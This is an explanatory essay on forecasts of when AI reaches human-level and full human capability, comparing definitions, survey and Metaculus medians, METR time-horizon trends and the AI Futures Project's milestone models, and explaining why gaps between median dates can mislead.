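# When AI might reach human level, when it might reach the full range of human abilities, and how uncertain both dates are

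## The two milestones and how to read a forecast of them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can handle the broad range of mental tasks that people handle, unlike a program that only plays chess or recognises speech. Researchers, companies and forecasting groups publish dates for its arrival that range from the next few years into the next century. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they use the name for systems of very different ability. A machine that can do what Einstein or Mozart did might arrive decades after one that can do the mental work of an ordinary adult, or almost immediately after it.

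Many forecasters therefore give two dates. The first is for human-level AI, which can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do. The second is for full human capability, which covers the whole range of human abilities, including those of exceptional people and, on some definitions, physical skill. The interval is the number of years between the two dates.

### Legg's minimal and full AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, suggested the term AGI in 2001 as the title for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Neither of them knew that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper on military technology. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an interview on Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg recalls that he meant it as the name of a field of study. Other people soon began to ask when AGI would arrive, which required a definition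 the term did not have. When Legg now meets someone whose predicted date for AGI is far from his own, he often finds that they expect much the same events but use the term differently.

Legg defines two milestones. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He sets the bar there because a lower one would include systems that fail at things we expect of anyone, while a much higher one would exclude a large part of humanity, whom we consider generally intelligent. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He separates the two because a developer who has built a typical mind may still lack some of the methods needed for extraordinary work. He places artificial superintelligence beyond full AGI, but says he has never found a definition of it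 without serious problems.

Legg also proposes a two-stage test for minimal AGI. The system first attempts perhaps thousands of cognitive tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team of people gets a month or two, with full access to the system's internals, to look for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The system qualifies only if they find none. This standard is demanding despite the word "minimal", because one persistent weakness is enough to delay the date when AI meets it.

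### Other pairs of definitions

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, use a series of levels instead of two thresholds. They grade systems by performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. Level 2, "Competent", starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and Level 3, "Expert", at the 90th. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the top two original levels: Level 4 starts at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and Level 5, "Superhuman", means outperforming every human. Morris and colleagues have since renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". A general system earns a level by reaching it on most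 cognitive tasks; physical tasks do not count.

They then sort older definitions of AGI into these levels, and the definitions differ widely. A 2023 argument that language models of the time were already AGI fits Level 1. Legg's early definition fits Level 2 best. The definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fits Level 4.

The forecasting site Metaculus, where anyone can register a prediction, takes another route and fixes a short list of tests for each milestone. An early version of its easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, still had AGI in the title. The site now asks instead about the first "weakly general AI". The early version has four criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person could meet easily:

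- The system reliably passes a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the type that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences that a reader can only interpret with common sense.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
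- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

One unified system has to do all of this. It must, for instance, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so four specialised programs combined would not count.

The harder Metaculus question is about the "first general AI system". *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, lists criteria that "at least some humans" could meet. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions meant to expose it as a machine. It must average 90% on a large collection of expert-knowledge questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the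 APPS benchmark on the first attempt. It must also have enough general robotic ability to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, given suitable hardware and instructions written for humans. A forecaster who is confident about software but doubtful about robots will therefore give a late date.

The last pair comes from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey in the series, which asked when two milestones would be reached. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported asking nearly the same questions of a much larger group of 2,778 people in autumn 2023. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for every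 occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

| Who defines the pair | Lower bar | Higher bar | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, on Google DeepMind's podcast | Minimal AGI: the cognitive things people can typically do, with no failures | Full AGI: the full spectrum of human cognition, exceptional feats included | Not required |
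| Morris and colleagues | Competent AGI (Level 2): at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Exceptional AGI (Level 4): at least the 99th percentile on most cognitive tasks | Not required |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI: chatbot-contest Turing test, common-sense sentences, SAT mathematics, one Atari game | First general AI system: two-hour adversarial Turing test, expert questions, programming, model-car assembly | Higher bar only |
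| Grace and colleagues | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Not excluded |

### The pairs do not line up

The four entries in the second column of the table describe different milestones, and HLMI differs most clearly from the rest. It covers every task, including those of a theoretical physicist, so a machine that met the definition would already be doing much of what Legg reserves for full AGI. It would also have to be cheaper than the physicist, a condition that neither Legg nor Morris and colleagues impose. Legg's even odds on minimal AGI by 2028 and the surveyed researchers' even odds on HLMI by 2047 are therefore forecasts of different milestones.

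HLMI and FAOL are hard to tell apart. An occupation is a set of tasks, or one complex task, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, or is close to being able to. Grace and colleagues make this point and find it surprising that their respondents place FAOL decades after HLMI. They say that, to the extent that the two terms describe the same event, the gap seems to come from how they framed the questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the instruction about feasibility rules out a deployment requirement. Some of the surveyed researchers may have interpreted FAOL the same way.

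Weakly general AI, by contrast, sets too low a bar, because passing four tests cannot establish that a system does everything a typical person does. Legg objects to fixed task lists because a developer may build something that passes the list and still fails at what almost anyone can do. The harder Metaculus question requires less cognitive ability than full AGI, since nothing on its list resembles inventing a physical theory, but more manual ability.

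Forecasts can also use the same label for different thresholds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, expands HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence" and defines it as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could meet that definition without matching people on up to a tenth of the tasks, quite possibly the hardest ones.

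Definitions of arrival also vary. Grace and colleagues ask when something becomes feasible, while a Metaculus question resolves on the date when a qualifying system becomes public. If a laboratory kept such a system unannounced for a year, the Metaculus date would be later than the feasibility date.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions account for only some of the disagreement among forecasters, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still forecast very different dates.

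### Uneven ability

Even with one agreed definition, an AI system would reach "human level" in different abilities at different times. Most of a child's abilities rise roughly together, but an AI system can outdo experts in mathematics and still lack an ability that every adult has. In December 2025, Legg gave the example of systems that could speak around 150 languages, which no person can, yet had trouble judging which of two cars in a picture was really larger when one stood further away. They were also poor at continual learning, the ability to build lasting skills over time that lets a new employee grow into a job.

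*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record this unevenness. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. The AI system and a large sample of people do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system gets a percentile in each faculty. The ten percentiles form a profile and are not averaged into one score. A system above the human median in nine faculties and below it in one has a significant weakness, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

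On such a profile, human-level AI is roughly a system that scores above the median in all ten faculties. Full human capability lies somewhere past the 99th percentile in all ten. Burnell and colleagues are cautious about the upper threshold because no practical sample of people covers everything humans can do. They also report large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. So far, the proposal describes how to measure AI against these thresholds but gives no date for reaching them.

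Whether a system counts as human-level depends partly on which people it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. The median adult cannot program at all, so a very weak system beats the median adult at programming while falling far short of the median programmer.

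Unevenness also affects the interval between the milestones. For each ability, there is a year in which AI reaches typical human performance and a year in which it matches the best humans. Human-level AI arrives in the latest of the "typical" years, because it requires every ability, and full human capability arrives in the latest of the "best" years. In an example with invented numbers, AI reaches the typical level in mathematics in 2024 and the best human level in 2028, while for learning on the job the years are 2031 and 2032. If those were the only two abilities, human-level AI would arrive in 2031 and full human capability in 2032. The interval would be one year, although mathematics took four years to go from typical to best. If a third ability, such as founding a new branch of science, reached the typical level by 2031 but the best human level only in 2050, the interval would grow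 to nineteen years.

The interval between the two milestones could therefore be short without AI going from average to genius in every ability. It may be enough that the last ordinary ability AI lacks is also the last obstacle to extraordinary work. Much of the forecasters' disagreement is about whether this is so. The first system to qualify as human-level AI in Legg's sense will therefore also hardly resemble an average person, since by then it will far exceed people in many of its other abilities.

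Some people in the field have concluded that asking for a date is a mistake. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thinks of AGI as "a moment in time". This is a fair objection to treating any announcement as the arrival of AGI. It is a weaker objection to a forecast that specifies a test, because there is a first time a system passes the test even if the abilities it needed arrived at different times.

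### Medians, quartiles and conditions

A forecast of either milestone spreads probability over a range of years. The year in a headline is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster or pooled group gives a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. A median of 2033 means that the forecaster considers the milestone equally likely to come before or after 2033, not that they predict it for that year.

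A forecast's quartiles show how wide its spread is. The forecaster gives a 25% chance that the event will happen by the lower quartile and a 75% chance that it will happen by the upper quartile. In late October 2025, the Metaculus page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020) also displayed the community's forecast for the first general AI system. The median was June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. The community thus saw a 25% chance of arrival within about three years and a 25% chance of a wait of almost twenty years or longer. The upper quartile is much further from the median than the lower quartile is, which is common in forecasts of this kind because the event cannot happen before today but has no latest possible date.

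Pooled medians also depend on the pooling method. In the researcher surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each set of three, average the curves, and read the median off the average. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. For example, a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view of a respondent who thinks the milestone may never come.

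The form of the question matters even more. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years ("when will the chance be 50%?"). They gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities ("what is the chance within 20 years?"). The median for HLMI was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. Nobody knows which form gives the more accurate answer, and the published figure weights them equally. This twofold difference is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions from a five-year shift between surveys.

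Many forecasts are conditional. The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so a researcher who feared a great war would leave that risk out of the answer. The FAOL question carried no such instruction. Forecasts are also often conditional on the milestone arriving by some date, as in "if it arrives before 2100, the median year is 2050". If the forecaster gives a 70% chance of arrival before 2100, the chance of arrival by 2050 is half of that, or 35%, and the unconditional median falls well after 2050. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the forecaster sound more confident of an early date than they are.

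### The gap between two medians is not the median interval

With two medians in hand, the obvious step is to subtract one from the other and call the result the expected interval. This can go badly wrong. Imagine a forecaster who considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | Human-level AI | Full human capability | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| B | 2032 | 2045 | 13 years |
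| C | 2050 | 2053 | 3 years |
| Median of the column | 2032 | 2045 | 3 years |

The two median dates are 13 years apart, but the median interval is 3 years. In two of the three futures, full human capability arrives within three years of the first milestone. Subtracting the median dates gives 13 because future B has the middle date in both columns, and B is the one future with a long interval.

Subtracting one median date from the other can also understate the typical interval. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2050, as before, and full human capability follows in 2034, 2033 or 2060 respectively. The medians are now 2032 and 2034, two years apart, but the intervals are six years, one year and ten years, with a median of six. The difference between two average dates, by contrast, always equals the average interval (in the table, five years and eight months). Forecasters seldom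 publish averages, though, because a small chance of a very late date makes the average much later.

To find the median interval between the two milestones, we need to know which first date goes with which second date. A forecaster can provide that link by stating the interval directly, as Legg does when he says that full AGI will follow minimal AGI by some years. The researcher surveys don't provide it. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, reports in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that some participants received the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. The gap of roughly seventy years between the two medians is therefore a difference between the answers of two groups, and nobody in either group stated an interval.

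Readers can also use the pairing to update their expectations when news arrives. If they learn that human-level AI arrived in 2028, they know they are in the table's future A and should expect full human capability a year later, so the 13-year gap no longer applies.

In October 2025, for example, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was October 2027, 68 months before the median for the first general AI system. On another Metaculus question, forecasters directly estimated the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Their median was 32.8, with quartiles of about 9 and 135. That is shorter than the 68-month gap, even though superintelligence sounds like a higher bar than general AI. Part of the mismatch may come from who took part, since only 332 people answered the interval question, compared with about 1,800 for the general AI system. But a community can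 hold both views without contradicting itself, for the reason the three futures show.

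## Forecasts of a few years to a decade between the milestones

Some developers of the most capable AI systems, and some full-time AI forecasters, expect only a few years between human-level AI and full human capability. They regard the abilities AI still lacks as ordinary research problems. They also point to how quickly AI systems have progressed from tasks that take a person minutes to tasks that take a working day or more. At that pace, even a large remaining gap would close quickly.

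### Legg's interval

Shane Legg has kept the same date for minimal AGI since he posted it on his blog in 2009. In the December 2025 interview on Google DeepMind's podcast, he told the host, Hannah Fry, that he still saw a 50% chance by 2028. Earlier in the conversation, he had said it could take one year or five, and guessed "probably about two or so". He said full AGI would come "three, four, five, six years later", and that he thought it would arrive within a decade.

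Accounts of the interview give different intervals because each includes only part of this exchange. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports three to six years, while the summary of the podcast episode says full AGI will arrive within a decade. Both are accurate. Three to six years after 2028 is 2031 to 2034. "Within a decade" is less precise, since it could mean by 2035, counting from the interview, or by 2038, counting from minimal AGI in 2028. Legg attached no probability to either figure. If minimal AGI arrives after 2028, the same interval would put full AGI later too.

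In an earlier interview, Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg gave search as an example of the extra methods that exceptional work may need. He said that real creativity requires searching through possibilities. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, found its famous move 37 by picking out an unlikely but plausible move and then using search to work out that it was very good. Language models at the time of the interview mostly blended things they had seen in human writing.

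Legg expects an interval of years rather than decades because he sees no fundamental obstacle to any of the missing abilities. Developers can improve visual reasoning by collecting data that requires it. Continual learning needs a design change, perhaps a store for new experiences that the developer later trains into the underlying model. He also argues that the human brain is not a natural upper limit on intelligence. The brain runs on about 20 watts, its signals travel at about 30 metres per second, and its channels carry 100 to 200 pulses per second. A data centre can use 200 megawatts, send signals at the speed of light and switch 10 billion times per second. Each of these figures is at least ten million times the brain's.

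The comparison with the brain is good evidence that machines can eventually go beyond people, but it gives no date, because nobody knows how long it will take to find the methods to use the hardware. Legg's claim about obstacles bears more directly on timing. It is an insider's judgement, and he works for a company with a stake in the research succeeding. He also says that there is "quite a long tail" of cognitive tasks on which AI is still below people. Since a single failure disqualifies a system under his test, these tasks cast more doubt on his 2028 date than on his interval between minimal and full AGI. If AI didn't match people on all of them until 2033, researchers would have had five more years to work on exceptional abilities by then, and full AGI might follow minimal AGI more closely.

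### Hassabis's dates

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gives one date instead of two, and brought it forward twice in less than a year. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces the changes:

| When he said it | Time to AGI | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
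| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 |

"I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in October. Part of his confidence comes from progress with agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out many steps of a task without waiting for instructions at each step.

It is less clear which of the two milestones Hassabis is dating. Tom's Guide describes his forecast as one for human-level AI, but the newsletter The AI Corner reports that his reference point is the human brain. If he means everything a human brain can do, his AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, and he now expects it two to six years earlier than Legg does. If he means the abilities of a typical person, the two colleagues agree almost exactly about the first milestone, and Hassabis has said nothing here about the second.

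Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, which is a reason to read his dates with some caution. He also says researchers still have to work out several abilities, including continual learning. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, objected to an earlier estimate of "three to five years", arguing that someone who isn't sure he knows every missing breakthrough is in a poor position to predict when they will all arrive.

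### The Metaculus medians

Metaculus provides a pooled forecast for each of its two questions. The October 2025 figures in the table come from the page for Anthony's question, and the July 2026 figures come from Metaculus's own list of AGI questions.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
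| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |

In August 2025 the gap had been about five years and three months. It then widened slightly before narrowing by about a year and a half, as forecasters moved their date for weakly general AI ten months later and their date for the first general AI system eight months earlier.

The later median date for weakly general AI, August 2028, is compatible with unchanged or even more optimistic expectations about the technology. On 28 October 2025, casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, showed a lower quartile of 9 April 2026 for weakly general AI. That date passed without a qualifying system. Anyone who learned only this would have to spread the remaining 75% of the probability over later years. The new median would then fall where 62.5% of the old probability had accumulated, which was between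 September 2027 and May 2031, a range that includes August 2028.

The gap between the forecasts for the two questions is only a rough estimate of the time between the milestones. It could be too long because the easier question sets a low bar and the harder one includes robotics, or too short because the harder question leaves out exceptional feats of thought.

Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions, will arrive. Forecasters gave a median of 22.4 months, with quartiles of about 5 months and 159 months (about 13 years). Only 240 people had answered.

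### The trend in task length

Many short forecasts rely on a measurement from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each takes a skilled person. They have an AI system attempt the tasks and work out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

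METR put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It was 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly seven months since 2019.

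The extrapolation is simple. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours. Since two multiplied by itself seven times is 128, that is about seven doublings. How long they take depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Year-long tasks, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | 2.3 years | Mid-2028 |
| 207 days | 4 years | Early 2030 |

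This also supports a short interval between the milestones. On an exponential trend, multiplying task length by 125 takes the same time from any starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI corresponds to tasks that take one working month, and full human capability to research projects that take ten working years. The second is 120 times as long as the first, so AI would again need about seven doublings, or between 1.7 and 4 years. Someone who expects decades between the milestones has to argue that the trend will slow down, or that task length does not capture what separates ordinary from exceptional work.

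A common complaint is that a 50% success rate is too low, since few employers would rely on someone who fails half their assignments. A stricter standard delays the dates but changes the slope only if reliability improves more slowly than the horizon. For example, if the length of task a system completes 80% of the time were a fifth of its 50% horizon, the delay would be 2.3 doublings, or about seven months at the fast rate and sixteen at the slow one.

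The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. METR needs tasks that it can score automatically, and most are in software, so the trend is weak evidence about Legg's examples of visual reasoning and learning on the job. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even within computing, easily scored tasks may be unrepresentative. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Naam accepts that today's systems are impressive and that many earlier projections were very accurate. His evidence covers only a few months and includes little from Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. Still, it measures the kind of work that matters for the forecast,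 and the gap between the two measurements was growing.

METR's tests have also reached their ceiling. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point in the table is a lower bound, and the path beyond it extrapolates to task lengths that nobody has measured well. METR's March 2026 correction matters little by comparison. It reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, which is a third of a doubling, or about a month at the fast rate.

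### The AI Futures Project's chain of milestones

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a simulation that dates the steps along such a path. Across its updates, the group uses four main milestones:

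- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** the system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
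- **Artificial superintelligence:** the system is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is close to full human capability, except that it excludes physical work. No step in the chain corresponds to human-level AI. An Automated Coder might still misjudge which of two cars in a picture is larger, and would then fail Legg's test. If human-level AI arrives between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the report's two milestones are closer together in time than those two steps.

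In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. They cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the rapid spread of coding agents, with Anthropic's Claude Code reaching $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

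In the AI Futures Project's comment section, Lifland explained why his forecast differs from Kokotajlo's. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model dates the Automated Coder to June 2028. Lifland's slightly slower doubling time for METR's horizon, 4.5 months instead of 4, moves it to October 2028. Kokotajlo also requires the Automated Coder to complete tasks of one working year with 80% success, while Lifland requires 125 working years. This moves the date by another 14 months, to December 2029. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, a 125-fold increase would take about 31 months, but in the model later doublings come faster than earlier ones.

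That assumption has a large effect on the result. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing only how quickly the doublings speed up can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Its author suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the right value, and recommends instead measuring how much AI speeds up the people who use it.

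In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the Automated Coder from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. At an uplift of 2, engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assume that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

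The calculation's weak point is its estimate of today's uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in an April 2026 survey, but people easily overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a starting value of 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the calculation gives 33 months instead of 21, which moves the date to spring 2029. A starting value of 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. Even a large error in this method's most disputed input therefore shifts its date much less than an error in how fast the doublings speed up shifts the time-horizon method's date.

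The group also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company to a level its members associate with an Automated Coder. The three methods (horizons, uplift and revenue) gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. A separate comparison gave a similar result, with the Automated Coder arriving in mid-2027 if events continue at 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The same three people chose the inputs for every method, which weakens this agreement as evidence, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

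How quickly AI improves at "research taste", the judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, is the most important setting for the years after the Automated Coder. Under Kokotajlo's April settings, superintelligence follows the Automated Coder after one year. Changing only this setting to Lifland's lower estimate extends that to 1.75 years. Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes before superintelligence, so both figures leave little time between human-level AI and full human capability. These short times depend on AI speeding up AI research and would not follow from the trend in task length alone.

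In August the group lengthened its estimate of this period slightly, because developers need time to train a new model before they benefit from a better method. In their personal forecasts, Lifland and Halstead then shortened the period to account for AI's contribution to designing and producing computer chips, which the model leaves out. Halstead thinks that including it would make a wait of five years or more quite unlikely. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, he also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

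The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires expert performance on "virtually all" cognitive tasks but does not say how many may be missing. A reader of the April update raised this problem and suggested that the last few per cent are the hardest. If so, a system could meet a loose version of the definition years before it met a strict one, which corresponds to full human capability.

### The revision of November 2026

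The group greatly shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. Five days earlier, METR had published a report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, though they considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that these estimates would put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whereas in August they had judged it to be behind.

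In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The whole group now thinks this milestone will probably arrive in 2027. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, so it doesn't account for major limits that governments or companies might impose. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thinks any error is very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

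Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed it from the published version of the report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", and also called for far more concrete data. METR's estimate is based on scores in well-specified tests, so Naam's objection that tests differ from real work applies to it too.

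Some commentators who found the new evidence persuasive changed their forecasts less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

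## Forecasts that put full capability decades away

Researchers who publish at the main AI conferences give much later dates than the developers and full-time forecasters do. AI Impacts has asked them about HLMI (machines do every task better and more cheaply than people) and FAOL (the same for every occupation) in four surveys:

| Survey | HLMI median | FAOL median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
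| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the survey results that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL has almost halved since 2022, but mainly because respondents moved both dates closer. In 2022, respondents put HLMI 38 years away and FAOL 142. By 2024, both figures had roughly halved, to 18 and 74. FAOL was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 and 4.1 times as far in 2024, so there is no sign that researchers have come to see the two milestones as the same event.

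Despite these late medians, the pooled forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037.

### Who answered

For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in the 2023 round was 15%.

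A low response rate distorts the result only if people who expect early or late dates are more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes several precautions against this. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and people who didn't reply got many reminders. However, Grace found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia, who expect HLMI earlier, were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Correcting for this imbalance would make the HLMI date slightly earlier.

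Who was invited probably matters more. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Those researchers are the most likely to give dates like Legg's. The answers were also about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate GPT-5 and the later systems whose time horizons led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts.

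Most respondents had not studied the question in depth either. In 2023, only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace defends asking them anyway because policy already rests on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are better than unstated ones. She also says individual answers vary so widely that most must be quite inaccurate, and she recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

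### What the 56 years measure

No respondent estimated the time between HLMI and FAOL, because different people answered the two questions. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average. The gap between their forecasts must therefore come mostly from differences between the questions.

The questions differed in what preceded them as well as in the words "task" and "occupation". People in the FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for it, before giving a date for all occupations. The HLMI group was not asked these earlier questions. Someone who has just pictured the job that is hardest to automate is unlikely to say that every job could be automated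 within twenty years. Physical work may also have come to mind more easily in the FAOL group, which had just thought about surgery and driving.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Even if the preparatory questions explain all of it, we still wouldn't know which date is the better forecast. Thinking about particular jobs might correct a careless answer, or it might make the respondent focus too much on one difficult case.

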